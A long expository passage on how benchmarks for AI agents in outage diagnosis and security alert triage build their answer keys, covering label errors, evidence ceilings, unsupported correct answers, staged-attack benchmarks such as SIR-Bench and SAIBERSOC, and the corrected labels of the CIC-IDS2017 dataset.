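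A fault's visible effects may also fit several causes. A service could be slow because it is short of processor time, because the network is slow or because its code is badly written. The effects of one fault may mix with those of another. In the Market deployment that Gopal and Krishnan audited, half of the faults came less than 27 minutes after the previous one, so traces of an earlier fault are often present when a 30-minute window opens.

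Those leftovers can penalise sensible behaviour. Gopal and Krishnan had told their agent to prefer the component whose trouble started first, a reasonable rule since causes come before effects. On Market's second deployment, 53% of the start times the agent gave fell exactly on the edge of the window. When they deleted that instruction, the share dropped to 15% and the number of solved cases rose from 11 to 19. They suspect the agent had been picking up the previous fault, but they have not tested this directly. If they are right, some of the errors in their audit come from how the benchmark spaces its faults, and an agent following the same rule might do better on a real outage.

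Small mismatches between a label and the telemetry also cause problems. One Market label names the component "frontend", while the telemetry lists only individual copies such as "frontend-0". A system that names the right copy could lose the point.

The evidence sets a ceiling on the score. If e stands for everything a system can observe in a case and c for a possible cause, the best average accuracy that any system can reach is

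ceiling = Σ P(e) × max P(c | e)

The best strategy is always to name the most likely cause given the evidence, and the ceiling on accuracy is how often that cause is right. Suppose that in 80 of 100 cases the evidence fits only one cause, and in the other 20 it fits two equally likely causes. A perfect investigator would get all 80 right and, on average, half of the 20, for a score of 90%. The remaining 10% would look like reasoning mistakes, even though better reasoning could not prevent them.

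Designers can rarely calculate the highest possible score on real telemetry, but it is at least as high as the best score so far, apart from luck. On Market's second deployment, Gopal and Krishnan's best version solved 33 of 78 cases (42%). Random guessing explains little of this, because it would pick the right component and reason about once in 840 attempts. The highest possible score there is therefore between 42% and 100%.

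### Right answers without the evidence

A system can also name the right cause for poor reasons. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 754 faults in OnlineBoutique, a demonstration shop with 11 services, and TrainTicket, a rail booking system with 41. For each fault, they recorded what 12 diagnostic tools would return, so every AI system could choose its own queries while investigating the same incident. They also listed the facts an investigator should establish before naming the cause.

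In one case, requests to the shop's currency converter failed. Kubernetes forwards requests only to programs with certain tags, and a faulty setting required a tag that the converter's programs didn't have. An investigator has to establish that no program is receiving the requests (M1). The investigator then has to find out which tags the setting requires (M2) and which tags the programs have (M3), or get both from a single configuration file (M4). The evidence is complete when

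M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3))

is true. A system that establishes only M1 and M2 has half of what the bracket requires, so its coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 75%. It may name the right cause, but it has never checked that the tags differ.

GPT-5 named the right component and fault type in 68% of cases on each application. It did so with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases, which is nearly half of its correct answers. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, more often had complete evidence but gave the wrong answer.

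| Share of all cases | GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | GPT-5, TrainTicket | Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cause, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 29.4% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Wrong cause, complete evidence | 3.9% | 1.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

GPT-5 could often guess well from a few clues, while Qwen3-14B often gathered the necessary facts but drew the wrong conclusion. A benchmark that scores only outcomes, as SOC-bench does, would show that GPT-5 is more accurate but not that they fail in different ways.

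The list of required facts is also an answer key, so it could be wrong too. Two practitioners reviewed it independently and a third settled their disagreements, which changed 9.4% of the annotations. Wang and colleagues then examined 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models, including GPT-5. In 73, the model found a revealing error message but did not trace it to its source, and in 22 it guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. Only 5 reached the cause by a valid route that the list had missed.

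How serious the 73 are depends on what happens after the diagnosis. In one TrainTicket case, a service was set to contact its database on port 34001. The system found that connections to this address failed and correctly diagnosed a wrong port, but never checked which port the database used. Many engineers would make the same diagnosis and look up the right port while fixing it. However, connections would also have failed if the database had been down, and changing the port would not have fixed that.

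Guessing is also easier in the benchmark than in practice, because each system receives a list of the possible components and types of fault. In another case, a product catalogue's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the system correctly chose "artificial delay" from the list without ever opening the source code, which contained a deliberate three-second pause. Without the list, few investigators would suggest that someone had added a pause on purpose.

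Other studies have found similar results. According to *DataTrace* (2026), OpenRCA 2.0, a 500-case successor to OpenRCA, found that many correct identifications had no grounding in the evidence. *DataTrace* also cites a study that found "lucky" passes among AI systems that write software. The human SOC analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' experiment also often reached the right verdict without giving a correct reason.

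Unsupported answers affect comparisons between systems. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, inside several programs that organise its investigation. With either Reflection or OpenCode, the model found the right cause in 84% of OnlineBoutique cases, but the evidence was complete in 68% of cases with Reflection and 81% with OpenCode. A company that wants engineers to check the diagnosis before acting on it has good reason to prefer OpenCode, though it used more computation.

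### Excluding bad cases

A designer can repair a case that has a faulty label or too little evidence, as in the previous section, or leave it out. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left such cases out of RCAtlas, a benchmark that draws on eight public datasets, including both versions of OpenRCA. They screened 542 of the 2,359 available cases and rejected 194, or 36% of those screened. The counts below add up to more than 194 because some cases broke several rules. The last column explains why each kind of case would be a poor test.

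| Reason for exclusion | Cases | Problem if the case stays in |
|---|---|---|
| The period before the fault is not clean, or another fault is close by | 69 | There is no normal behaviour to compare with |
| The telemetry shows no evidence of the fault | 56 | Only a guess can be right |
| Data are incomplete | 38 | The decisive evidence may be missing |
| Less than a third of the window remains after the fault starts | 37 | Symptoms have little time to appear |
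| There are several faults in a scenario meant to have one | 20 | A system can lose points for finding a real fault |
| The faulty component or its data are missing | 14 | Nothing in the data points to the answer |
| Labels contradict each other | 8 | No answer can agree with all of them |
| The case fails a preliminary check for multiple faults | 5 | It may be unclear which fault caused which symptom |

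Bi and colleagues also removed traces of the tools that had caused the faults, such as the tools' own log entries, and withheld the type of fault, because these would have revealed the answer. They selected 90 of the 348 remaining cases before running any of the systems, so they could not favour cases that suited a particular system.

A security benchmark can use the same checklist, but a case may pass it for one question and not for another. In the database intrusion at the Illinois supercomputing centre, the compromised server set off alerts only once it began scanning outside machines. If a designer supplies only those alerts, the case is a fair test of whether the server was compromised. It fails the evidence rule for how the intruder got in, unless the designer adds logs showing the login to the account with no password. A time window that closed at 03:45, three minutes after the break-in,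 would leave out nearly all the scanning. For the clean-period rule, the designer would need to check whether any other intruder was active on the server beforehand.

The evidence rule is the hardest to apply because it requires a judgment about whether the fault left a visible trace. Bi and colleagues rejected a case only if neither an automatic check nor a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found evidence of the fault. The model was given the label, so it could accept weak evidence too readily, as Gopal and Krishnan's second agent could. It was also given only the twelve measurements that had changed most, so it could miss a subtle fault. If the model and the systems under test miss the same kinds of evidence, the screening will tend to remove cases those systems would fail, which will raise their scores.

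Bi and colleagues found three bad cases that passed anyway, in which the data themselves explained the systems' failures: one had no clear signal on the faulty machine, one had left almost no trace, and in one an unlabelled burst of activity on another machine drew attention away from the faulty one. Three cases out of 90 matter little when systems score 50%. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, using the company's Codex program to investigate, named the faulty component first in 87% of cases. That leaves about 12 errors, and these three cases could account for a quarter of them.

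Excluding the cases without evidence also changes what the score measures, because a system never has to recognise that it cannot find the cause. Engineers and analysts have to do this in real outages and intrusions. A designer can keep the 56 rejected cases as a separate test of whether a system reports that the evidence is insufficient.

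## SIR-Bench and other replayed attacks: building the truth instead of inheriting it

Cloud-OpsBench creates its own faults, so it doesn't need an engineer's report to establish what went wrong. Security researchers can do the same by attacking a system they control and recording the results. SIR-Bench, an April 2026 benchmark from Amazon researchers, takes this approach to intrusions into cloud accounts.

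### How SIR-Bench builds a case

SIR-Bench is built from 129 anonymised patterns extracted from Amazon's internal records of past incident responses. The patterns cover unauthorised access, password guessing, misconfigurations and malicious files. A program called Once Upon A Threat re-enacted each pattern in dedicated cloud accounts, which produced real logs. Variations on the patterns brought the total to 794 cases, about six per pattern.

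Engineers labelled each case with a verdict and a list of findings that a good investigation should produce. The agent under test receives an alert and investigates with the usual cloud tools, chiefly CloudTrail, Amazon's log of the commands that people and programs issue in an account. It gets credit for the right verdict and, separately, for novel findings, meaning expected facts that were not already in the alert. The second score is meant to expose agents that only reword the alert. A language model acts as judge and assumes that nothing happened unless the agent supplies concrete evidence that something did.

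### What still comes from people

Amazon's responders still determine which incidents the benchmark covers. An attack that none of them noticed left no response record, so there was no pattern to replay. Staging can correct wrong labels only for recorded incidents, so SIR-Bench misses unnoticed attacks, as GUIDE does.

Engineers also decided what counts as a finding. They agreed with one another on 94.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.87, and their lists of findings overlapped by 81.3%. Open-ended lists naturally differ more than yes-or-no verdicts. The disagreement over 5.8% of verdicts is more surprising, since the script fixes what happened. The engineers probably disagreed because an administrator and an intruder can issue exactly the same commands. The two then differ in whether they had permission, which in a staged case depends on the story the designer attaches to the script.

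The six or so cases from each pattern are also not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a pattern will probably fail most of its variations. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per pattern and ρ is the correlation between results within a pattern. If ρ were 0.5, the 794 cases would carry about as much information as 220 independent ones.

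### The scores and a misprinted formula

Amazon's researchers tested their own agent. It detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. They combined the two rates in an F-beta score, a relative of F1 that lets the designer give one kind of error more weight. In its usual form, with the rejection rate R in the place of precision and the detection rate D in the place of recall, it is

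F = (1 + β²) × D × R / (β² × R + D)

With β at 3, the usual formula gives 0.941 for the reported rates, close to the published score of 0.942. The formula printed in the paper attaches β² to D instead of R and gives about 0.75. The published score is therefore probably right and the printed formula a misprint, but anyone who copied that formula would reward the wrong agents. An agent that catches every attack and clears half of the false alarms scores 0.91 with the usual formula and 0.53 with the printed one. An agent that misses a fifth of the attacks but clears 95% of the false alarms scores 0.81 with the usual formula and 0.93 with the printed one.

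Even the correct form doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If only 10 of 1,000 alerts showed real attacks and the agent's rates stayed the same, it would flag nearly all 10, along with about 263 harmless alerts. Fewer than 4% of its flags would be real attacks.

The agent made 5.67 novel findings per attack case, 41.9% of those expected. Coverage was lowest in the cases with malicious files, at 18.0%. The researchers explain that CloudTrail does not record what happens inside a machine, such as which programs run. If so, the answer key includes findings that no agent could have made from the logs it had. The designers should have left these out or scored them separately, as with outages whose telemetry shows no trace of the fault.

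The reported results show the agent making at least three novel findings in 64.6% of attack cases and at least five in 68.4%. These figures can't both be right, because every case with at least five findings also has at least three.

### Comparing the agent with human analysts

According to the researchers, human analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. By those figures, the agent is better at catching attacks and about as good at rejecting false alarms. But the human rates come from operational data, so the analysts and the agent did not work on the same cases.

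The analysts' detection rate may be overstated, because operational data include only the attacks that somebody eventually discovered. If analysts catch 80 of 100 attacks and only 10 of the other 20 ever come to light, the recorded detection rate will be 80 out of 90, or 89%, instead of 80%. On the other hand, the analysts may have faced harder cases, and they had a queue to get through. Nobody can tell from the published rates which effect is larger.

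A fair comparison requires giving people the staged attacks too. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) worked out how to do this in *SAIBERSOC*, before language models were involved, to measure human teams. They took the idea from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, where physicists don't know when a real signal will arrive, so they inject artificial ones to check that their detection procedure works. SAIBERSOC assembles recorded pieces of attack traffic into a complete intrusion, changes the addresses to fit the network, and plays the result into the traffic that the SOC monitors. A program then compares the analysts' reports with the attack script.

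Rosso and colleagues tried the method on 124 students in 63 groups, using the SOC of a university department. The students had 50 minutes to find two attacks. One imitated Mirai, malicious software that takes over devices with weak passwords, and set off several serious alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off only one. About half the groups worked with the default detection rules. For the rest, the researchers had switched off 14% of the active rules. The disabled rules concerned policy violations such as chat programs and were irrelevant to this SOC.

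| | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer rules (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reported the Mirai attack | 10 | 12 |
| Groups that reported the Exim attack | 9 | 17 |
| Groups that reported at least one | 57% | 71% |
| All reports submitted | 73 | 89 |
| Reports about an injected attack | 19 | 29 |

The students were not professionals, knew there would be at least one attack, and earned a bonus for finding an attacker, so the rates are weak evidence about a working SOC. But the experiment does show that injecting attacks can reveal the effect of a small change in a SOC's set-up, at least for the quieter of the two attacks.

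The last two rows show a limit of the method. Of the 162 reports, 114 were not about an injected attack, and Rosso and colleagues call these false positives. But the background was real traffic from the department, so some of the 114 may have been right. The researchers had checked the most significant alerts in that traffic and found no sign of an attack, but they acknowledge that they could not guarantee there was none. Injecting attacks lets a designer measure sensitivity, because the designer knows about every injected attack, but measuring specificity also requires finding out what the rest of the traffic was.

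For SIR-Bench, Amazon could test its analysts and its agent on the same staged attacks, with the same tools and without telling either which alerts were staged. To distinguish detection rates of 97% and 88% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 120 independent attacks for each side. A company of Amazon's size could run this test, which would replace the weakest comparison in the paper.

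### True findings missing from the key

A designer who writes the attack script can still overlook some of its effects. In SAIBERSOC's Mirai scenario, the infected machine eventually scans the internal network for further targets. A student could reasonably call this lateral movement, meaning an intruder's spread from one machine to others, but Rosso and colleagues had not at first planned to accept that answer. Another group got no credit for finding that the malware had made an HTTP request, because it reported this in the comments without ticking "HTTP requests" on the form, and the researchers counted only the ticked boxes.

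In SIR-Bench, a program matches the agent's findings to the engineers' list by the words they share, and it agrees with human judgement on 91.3% of matches. Findings that aren't on the list, whether true or invented, don't affect the coverage score, so the agent gains nothing by looking further than the engineers did. Scoring precision as well would penalize any finding not on the list, even a true one. An agent that reported eight expected findings and four true ones missing from the list would have a precision of 67%, against 100% for an agent that stopped after the eight.

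The overlap between the engineers' lists gives some idea of how many findings they both missed. Suppose that two engineers independently list 16 findings each and have 13 in common, an overlap of 81%. Each found 13 of the other's 16, so the estimated total is 16 × 16 / 13, or 19.7, by the same method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Together the engineers listed 19, so they missed an estimated 0.7 findings. But this assumes that the two don't tend to miss the same things. Engineers with the same training who read the same logs do, so the true total is probably higher.

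Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *SecRespond* in a way that would allow a better check. They broke into ten cloud servers they set up themselves, and copied each server's disk before and after the attack. A designer can compare the two copies to list every file that changed. When an agent reports something outside SecRespond's 280 expert-written checkpoints, a reviewer can look for it among the changed files, add it to the answer key if the attack caused it, and rescore every system.

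SecRespond also shows why a staged key is worth the effort. Its designers arranged for 60–70% of the attackers' actions to raise no alert. A key based on responders' reports would probably omit many of these actions, because responders start from the alerts. The largest gap between an ordinary security scanner and the 23 language models that Wang, Chen and their co-authors tested was in detecting persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker return after a reboot or a clean-up. The scanner scored 2.1%, and the models averaged 58.8%.

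An answer key can also be too strict about how an agent reaches the truth. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, tested a program that directs a small language model's investigation, using simulated alerts with known causes. They accepted a verdict only if the agent cited an observation that no other cause could produce. When the program could decide when to stop, it correctly identified hidden communication over the internet's address system in six of 72 runs by ruling out every other cause, and all six counted as failures. Ruling out alternatives is often sound analysis, but it works only if the list of possible causes is complete, which it seldom is in a real SOC.

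### ALERT-BENCH: matching alerts to attack events

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, the triage benchmark with the three near-identical log lines. Its labelled recording is one of eight that the Austrian Institute of Technology made in 2022. Each contains four to six days of simulated office activity and a version of the same attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the recording in its original order into a SIEM, which raised alerts as it would on live data. They then compared each alert with the labelled events, counting it as an attack if it matched an attack event and as benign otherwise.

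The labels don't depend on any analyst's opinion, and the agent has to search the logs for its own evidence. Because the labels are known, the researchers could study why agents failed. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025. One of them, which searches step by step, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one returned a record. The agents were treating an empty search as evidence that the activity was harmless. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides.

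AIDA did far better than the five approaches, but a much simpler program that reads only the rule number could identify almost all the attack alerts in the sample. Two detection rules, both for errors that a web server returns to a faulty request, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 benign ones. The table compares this lookup with AIDA and the best of the five approaches, using counts calculated from the published rates.

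| System | Attack alerts caught (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five approaches | 134 | 1 | 0.74 |
| AIDA | 218 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Lookup of two rule numbers | 220 | 0 | 0.99 |

The comparison is a little unfair to AIDA, which was not told in advance that these two rules were always right. The lookup would also be useless on most real web servers, where broken links and search-engine crawlers cause errors of this kind all day. AIDA may have missed some attacks because it dismissed lone web errors on the grounds that they are usually harmless, which would be reasonable on a real server but was wrong on this benchmark.

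The 220 alerts also came from the early stages of the attack, when the intruder was looking for hidden pages and for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. Only two alerts in the sample concerned the intruder gaining administrator rights. AIDA missed one of them, which lowered its recall by less than half a percentage point. A SOC would care much more about that alert than about the 200th failed page request, so a designer should score each stage of the attack separately. Tsegai and colleagues do report results by stage, and rightly say that two alerts are too few to support a conclusion.

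On a second recording, with fewer and more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and had an F1 of 0.927. This result makes it less likely that the system depends on the two web rules. However, both recordings come from the same family of eight, and researchers have few alternatives. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) found only one existing alert dataset that met its requirements, and it also comes from those eight recordings.

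Counting every unmatched alert as benign is safe only if the list of attack events is complete. *DeepChronos* (2026) explains that data theft in the Austrian recordings begins near the start, during what looks like the quiet period before the attack. The designers did this deliberately, to expose detection systems that depend on clean training data. A researcher who labelled the early days as benign without checking the event list would also treat the theft as benign.

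Other designers have had to rely on similar assumptions. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, a June 2026 paper, takes its cases from OpTC, a public dataset of staged attacks with a written timeline. Three researchers read the timeline and searched the logs for the matching events. For five of the benign cases, they chose machines for which the timeline mentions no attack. These cases contain 60 seconds of logs, whereas the attack cases contain a 20-second window around the event. An agent could therefore use the length of the file as a clue to whether an attack occurred.

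### A key made from detection rules

Someone has to label every event before a designer can match alerts to them, which is slow. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) instead takes its answer key from detection rules written in Sigma, a public format for describing suspicious log entries. The benchmark tests threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alert has revealed. The researchers took recordings of 106 attack procedures from the public collection OTRF Security-Datasets, shifted the times, disguised the names, and combined the recordings into databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. An agent has to query the database to find the malicious events and submit the time of each one.

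Someone carried out real attack procedures, so there is a fact about which events were malicious. But the answer key contains only the events that the rules match, including any harmless ones matched by mistake. An agent that finds every malicious event could therefore score lower than a program that runs the same rules, just as the perfect defender scored lower than a copy of the analysts. The benchmark would then favour systems that resemble existing detection tools, although threat hunting is meant to find what those tools miss.

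Nobody has published how often this happens in the benchmark. The designers could find out by having experts label every event in a sample of the recordings. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* is a partial precedent. It also ran Sigma rules over Windows logs from a staged attack, but then reviewed the labels and corrected some of them.

Chona and colleagues tested five models that were current in April 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attacker behaviour, and none did. Gaps in the answer key can't explain such low scores, because the models also missed most of the events that the rules did recognise.

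MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports a much higher result for the same model, an average success rate of 46%. The two figures must count different things. The 46% may be an average over categories of attack, in which a category with three events weighs as much as one with 300, but the article does not explain the calculation. Kumar is the chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI for security operations and so has an interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports the same verdict for a longer list of models.

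### Labels that reflect events

Liu and Wang looked for public data on which to test their own system and concluded that none of the three closest datasets was suitable. They required that the alert alone not reveal the answer. The possible searches also had to differ in the resources they use and in how much they reveal, so that a good investigator has something to choose between. Finally, the labels had to reflect what happened rather than a labelling convention.

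GUIDE failed the third. Liu and Wang measured how much a customer's grade depends on which customer gave it. The uncertainty in a set of grades is the entropy

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of incidents with each grade. In GUIDE's training data this comes to 1.50 bits, and knowing the organisation alone removes 1.03 of them. Several large organisations had given every incident the same grade. Some of the effect must be real, since organisations face different threats and run different software. But within an organisation, looking up how it had graded the same detection rule before was right 91% of the time. Across organisations, the alert data did no better than always guessing the most common grade.

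ExCyTIn-Bench, a set of questions about a simulated company's logs, has objective answers but fails the first requirement. More than half of the 418 training questions name the alert that contains the answer, and most of the others paraphrase it, so the agent mainly has to look up an entry.

The third dataset was OTRF, from which Chona and colleagues took their attacks. Liu and Wang examined 27 of its recordings and treated every new service or scheduled task as an alert. This gave 46 alerts, eight of them attacks. A rule that checks only whether the name belongs to a Windows component classified 44 of the 46 correctly, because the people who staged the attacks mostly hadn't renamed their tools. Chona and colleagues disguise names in their version, which may remove this clue.

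One of the two exceptions is a good model for a test case, because its name suggested routine maintenance but two quick searches gave reason to suspect it. It was a scheduled task called EventCacheManager, in a folder where Windows keeps its own tasks. The searches showed that a user's account had created it, whereas machine accounts had created the other 17 task events in Windows folders, and that the user had logged in over the network from another computer.

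Liu and Wang conclude that public data lack attacks that look like routine administration and routine administration that looks like an attack. They call for pairing the two and labeling each case by what the person did. For example, the administrator who copies a database at midnight could be paired with an intruder who does the same with a stolen password. Only the administrator would have an approved change request, so an agent would have to check for one to tell them apart.

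### The cost of replay

Designers rarely build such pairs because harmless activity is harder to stage than an attack, which follows a script. In an ordinary office, thousands of people do things for reasons nobody wrote down, and the oddest of these cause the most trouble in a real SOC. Most designers would not have thought of the forgotten test scanner in Illinois or the students' tunnels in Florida.

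When the benign side is too simple, a high score may require little skill. Liu and Wang acknowledge this problem in their own simulation. It has 24 tasks, and each search returns a tidy result such as "many accounts failing from many source IPs" instead of raw log lines, so the agent doesn't have to read messy logs, which is a large part of an analyst's work. Their controlling program completed 91.7% of the cases without a language model.

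Realism is also hard to check. Wang, Chen and their co-authors chose SecRespond's scenarios to match the mix of alerts and weaknesses on 372 servers that attackers had compromised. That is more than most designers do, but these are again servers where somebody noticed the intrusion. A scripted attacker also behaves the same way whatever the defender does, while a real one may change tactics after losing access to a machine. Staged attacks can also be mislabeled. Researchers had to correct the labels in CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of staged network attacks.

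In a fully staged network, the designer knows the cause of almost everything, but the background activity is artificial. Injecting attacks into a working SOC, as in SAIBERSOC, keeps the background real, but it may contain real attacks that nobody has detected. A SOC could inject 100 staged attacks into a few months of live alerts and have experienced analysts review a random sample of the rest. The staged attacks would show how many intrusions the agent misses, and the sample would show how often it raises a false alarm. If the agent flags something in the background that turns out to be a real intrusion, the designer should count it as a success and the SOC should respond to it.

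## CIC-IDS2017: a staged attack dataset whose labels had to be corrected

In July 2017, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick recorded CIC-IDS2017, a dataset for testing intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks in network traffic. The institute's researchers ran every attack themselves and published the timetable, yet three later audits found errors in the labels. *Machine Learning and Port Scans* (2023), a review of research on detecting port scans, found that 47% of 34 experiments used the dataset.

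### Labelling by time and address

Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani introduced the dataset in *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization* (2018). *cic ids2017*, an entry in the catalogue of the research institute FKIE-CAD, lists 14 machines, four more for the attackers, and about five days of recording. Software agents imitated office workers by browsing, sending email and moving files. The dataset's web page, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017*, gives the time of each attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim. On Friday 7 July, for example, a botnet (a group of infected machines under one controller) was active from 10:02 to 11:02.

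The raw recording consists of packets, the small units in which computers exchange data. The program CICFlowMeter grouped them into flows, each meant to be one connection. Packets belong to the same flow if they have the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. The program then calculated about 80 measurements for each flow, such as its duration and number of packets.

The labels came from the attack timetable. A flow from an attacker to a victim during an attack received the name of that attack, and every other flow counted as benign. About 20% of the 2.8 million flows received an attack label. *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021) describes this labeling method as one of the most widely used for network data, because it is simple.

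### How a planned attack gets a wrong label

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined CICFlowMeter's source code and the raw packets and found that the program cut connections short. Most of this traffic uses TCP, in which a connection ends only after each side has sent a closing signal. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first signal and put the leftover packets, usually two, in a new flow with the same label. These leftovers made up 25.9% of all flows. A detector could therefore be credited with catching an attack when it had flagged only the end of a connection.

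The leftovers sometimes caused a worse error, which swapped the next flow's source and destination. The labelling rule depends on direction, so it could mark an attack flow with swapped endpoints as benign.

The timetable was also imprecise, and an attacker's address can change during an attack. On the Thursday, the attackers broke into a Windows Vista machine and used it to scan all the other office computers. A rule that looks only for the original attacker's address would miss that scan. Only 36 flows were originally labelled as part of the break-in, far fewer than a scan of about a dozen machines would normally produce. Most of the scan was therefore probably labelled benign.

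Other flows were labeled as attacks because their addresses and times matched, but they contained no attack. The infected machines kept trying to reach the botnet's controller, which rejected about two out of three attempts. When an attack overloaded the web server, later connections failed and were also labeled as attacks. Garcia and Valeros (2023), in *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets*, add that an infected computer's operating system sends routine traffic that is not malicious.

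The DoS Hulk attack, which accounts for 41% of the original attack flows, did not work. It is meant to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, but the version used here instructed the server to close them. Engelen and colleagues do not think these flows can serve as examples of the attack. Relabelling cannot fix this, because the label already identifies the tool correctly.

### What the audits found

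Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the raw packets. They first repaired the connections, then created a new category, "Attempted", for attack flows in which the attacker sent no data. They left port scans out of this category because a scan needs no data. At each stage they trained a random forest on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest, counting "Attempted" flows as benign.

| Type of attack | Flows: original | Flows: repaired | Flows: relabelled | F1: original | F1: repaired | F1: relabelled |
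|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Website password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest (server overload) | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

By these counts, the second step removed the attack label from 67% of the botnet flows and 96% of the cross-site scripting flows. Across all attack types, it relabelled 9,103 flows, only 0.4% of the dataset. The detector's overall accuracy was 0.99 at every stage, so a researcher looking only at accuracy would have missed the effect of the label changes.

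The paper's table gives 447,362 "Attempted" flows instead of 9,103. This is almost certainly a slip, because the benign flows fell by exactly 447,362 in the first step. The smaller figure also fits the statement that the corrections affected just over 20% of the original flows.

Engelen and colleagues retrained the model on each version of the data, and the relabelling made the task easier, so the higher scores do not show that earlier detectors were better than people thought. On the original data, the model had learned to recognise botnet traffic by the signal that a machine sends when it refuses a connection, so it was detecting failed connections instead of working ones. The new labels also follow a rule that a detector can learn from the flow measurements, which show whether the attacker sent any data, and part of the gain may come from learning that rule.

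The "Attempted" category separates what the attacker intended from what happened, a distinction that would have helped with the blocked traffic at the university SOC. Counting "Attempted" flows as benign makes sense for a detector that sees one flow at a time, but it would be a mistake for an AI agent that can search a whole morning's logs, because repeated rejected connection attempts to the same outside address are good evidence of an infection.

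*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) examined the recording as well as the labels. It reported packets out of order, duplicated packets, and attacks that the institute carried out but did not label correctly, possibly including the Thursday scan. Duplicated packets distort a flow's measurements even if its label is right.

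Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) audited CIC-IDS2017 again, along with its 2018 successor, in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. Although Engelen had already published one correction, they reported many errors that nobody had documented before and released a second corrected version.

Similar errors occur in other datasets. *Pillars of Sand* (Engelen, Flood and colleagues, 2022) manually checked 67 attack types in five popular datasets, including CIC-IDS2017. It found mislabelled data in 20 types, and in six of these more than half of the flows were mislabelled.

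### Scores and rankings

The errors in CIC-IDS2017 are systematic, so they can reverse the ranking of two detectors. After the connections were repaired, the dataset had 2,208 botnet flows, of which 738 carried data and 1,470 were empty. If one detector flags only the flows with data and another flags only the empty ones, their F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.80 before the relabelling. After it, their scores are 1 and 0.

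Engelen and colleagues published results only for random forest, the method with the best average F1, so their figures show that scores changed but not whether the ranking of real detectors did. Liu and colleagues claim more broadly that the errors "challenge the findings of numerous publications".

The ranking of attacks by difficulty did change. Botnet traffic had the third-lowest F1 of the 15 categories on the original data, but on the corrected data it scored higher than port scans. A researcher who used the original scores to decide which attacks needed better detectors would have been misled.

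### The corrected data in 2026

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, November 2026) starts from the version that Liu and colleagues released and cleans it further. Zaro removed exact duplicates and flows with identical measurements but different labels, which together made up 384,774 of the 2,099,971 flows (18%). Only 7,695 port scan flows remained, compared with about 159,000 in the 2021 correction.

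Removing duplicates prevents a detector from being tested on flows that were also in its training data. Removing contradictory flows is harder to justify. No detector limited to these measurements could classify them all correctly, but real networks also produce harmless and malicious connections that look the same, so a test without such flows is easier than detecting attacks on a real network.

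Correcting the labels did not make the usual test informative. Four detectors trained on the cleaned data each caught at least 99.9% of the attacks, and their F1 scores, 0.986 or 0.987, were too close for a ranking to mean much. Large differences appeared only when Zaro left one family of attacks out of training and tested the detectors on it. On average, random forest caught 76% of the unfamiliar attacks, a related method called XGBoost caught 40%, and two neural networks caught 26% and 23%.

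### Old labels in a benchmark for language models

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SIABench, a benchmark that tests language models on incident analysis. It includes 135 alerts that a model must classify as true or false positives, 35 of them from CIC-IDS2017. To produce these 35, Jajodia and colleagues split the recorded traffic into segments of about 10,000 packets and ran two standard detection tools on them. They labelled an alert a true positive if it matched only malicious flows, and a false positive if it matched benign flows or came from a segment with no known attack.

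They cite only the original 2018 paper, do not mention a corrected version, and use the published attack times to separate benign traffic from attacks, so they probably used the original labels. If so, an alert on an attack those labels missed, such as the Thursday scan, would count as a false positive, and a model that recognised the attack would lose a point.

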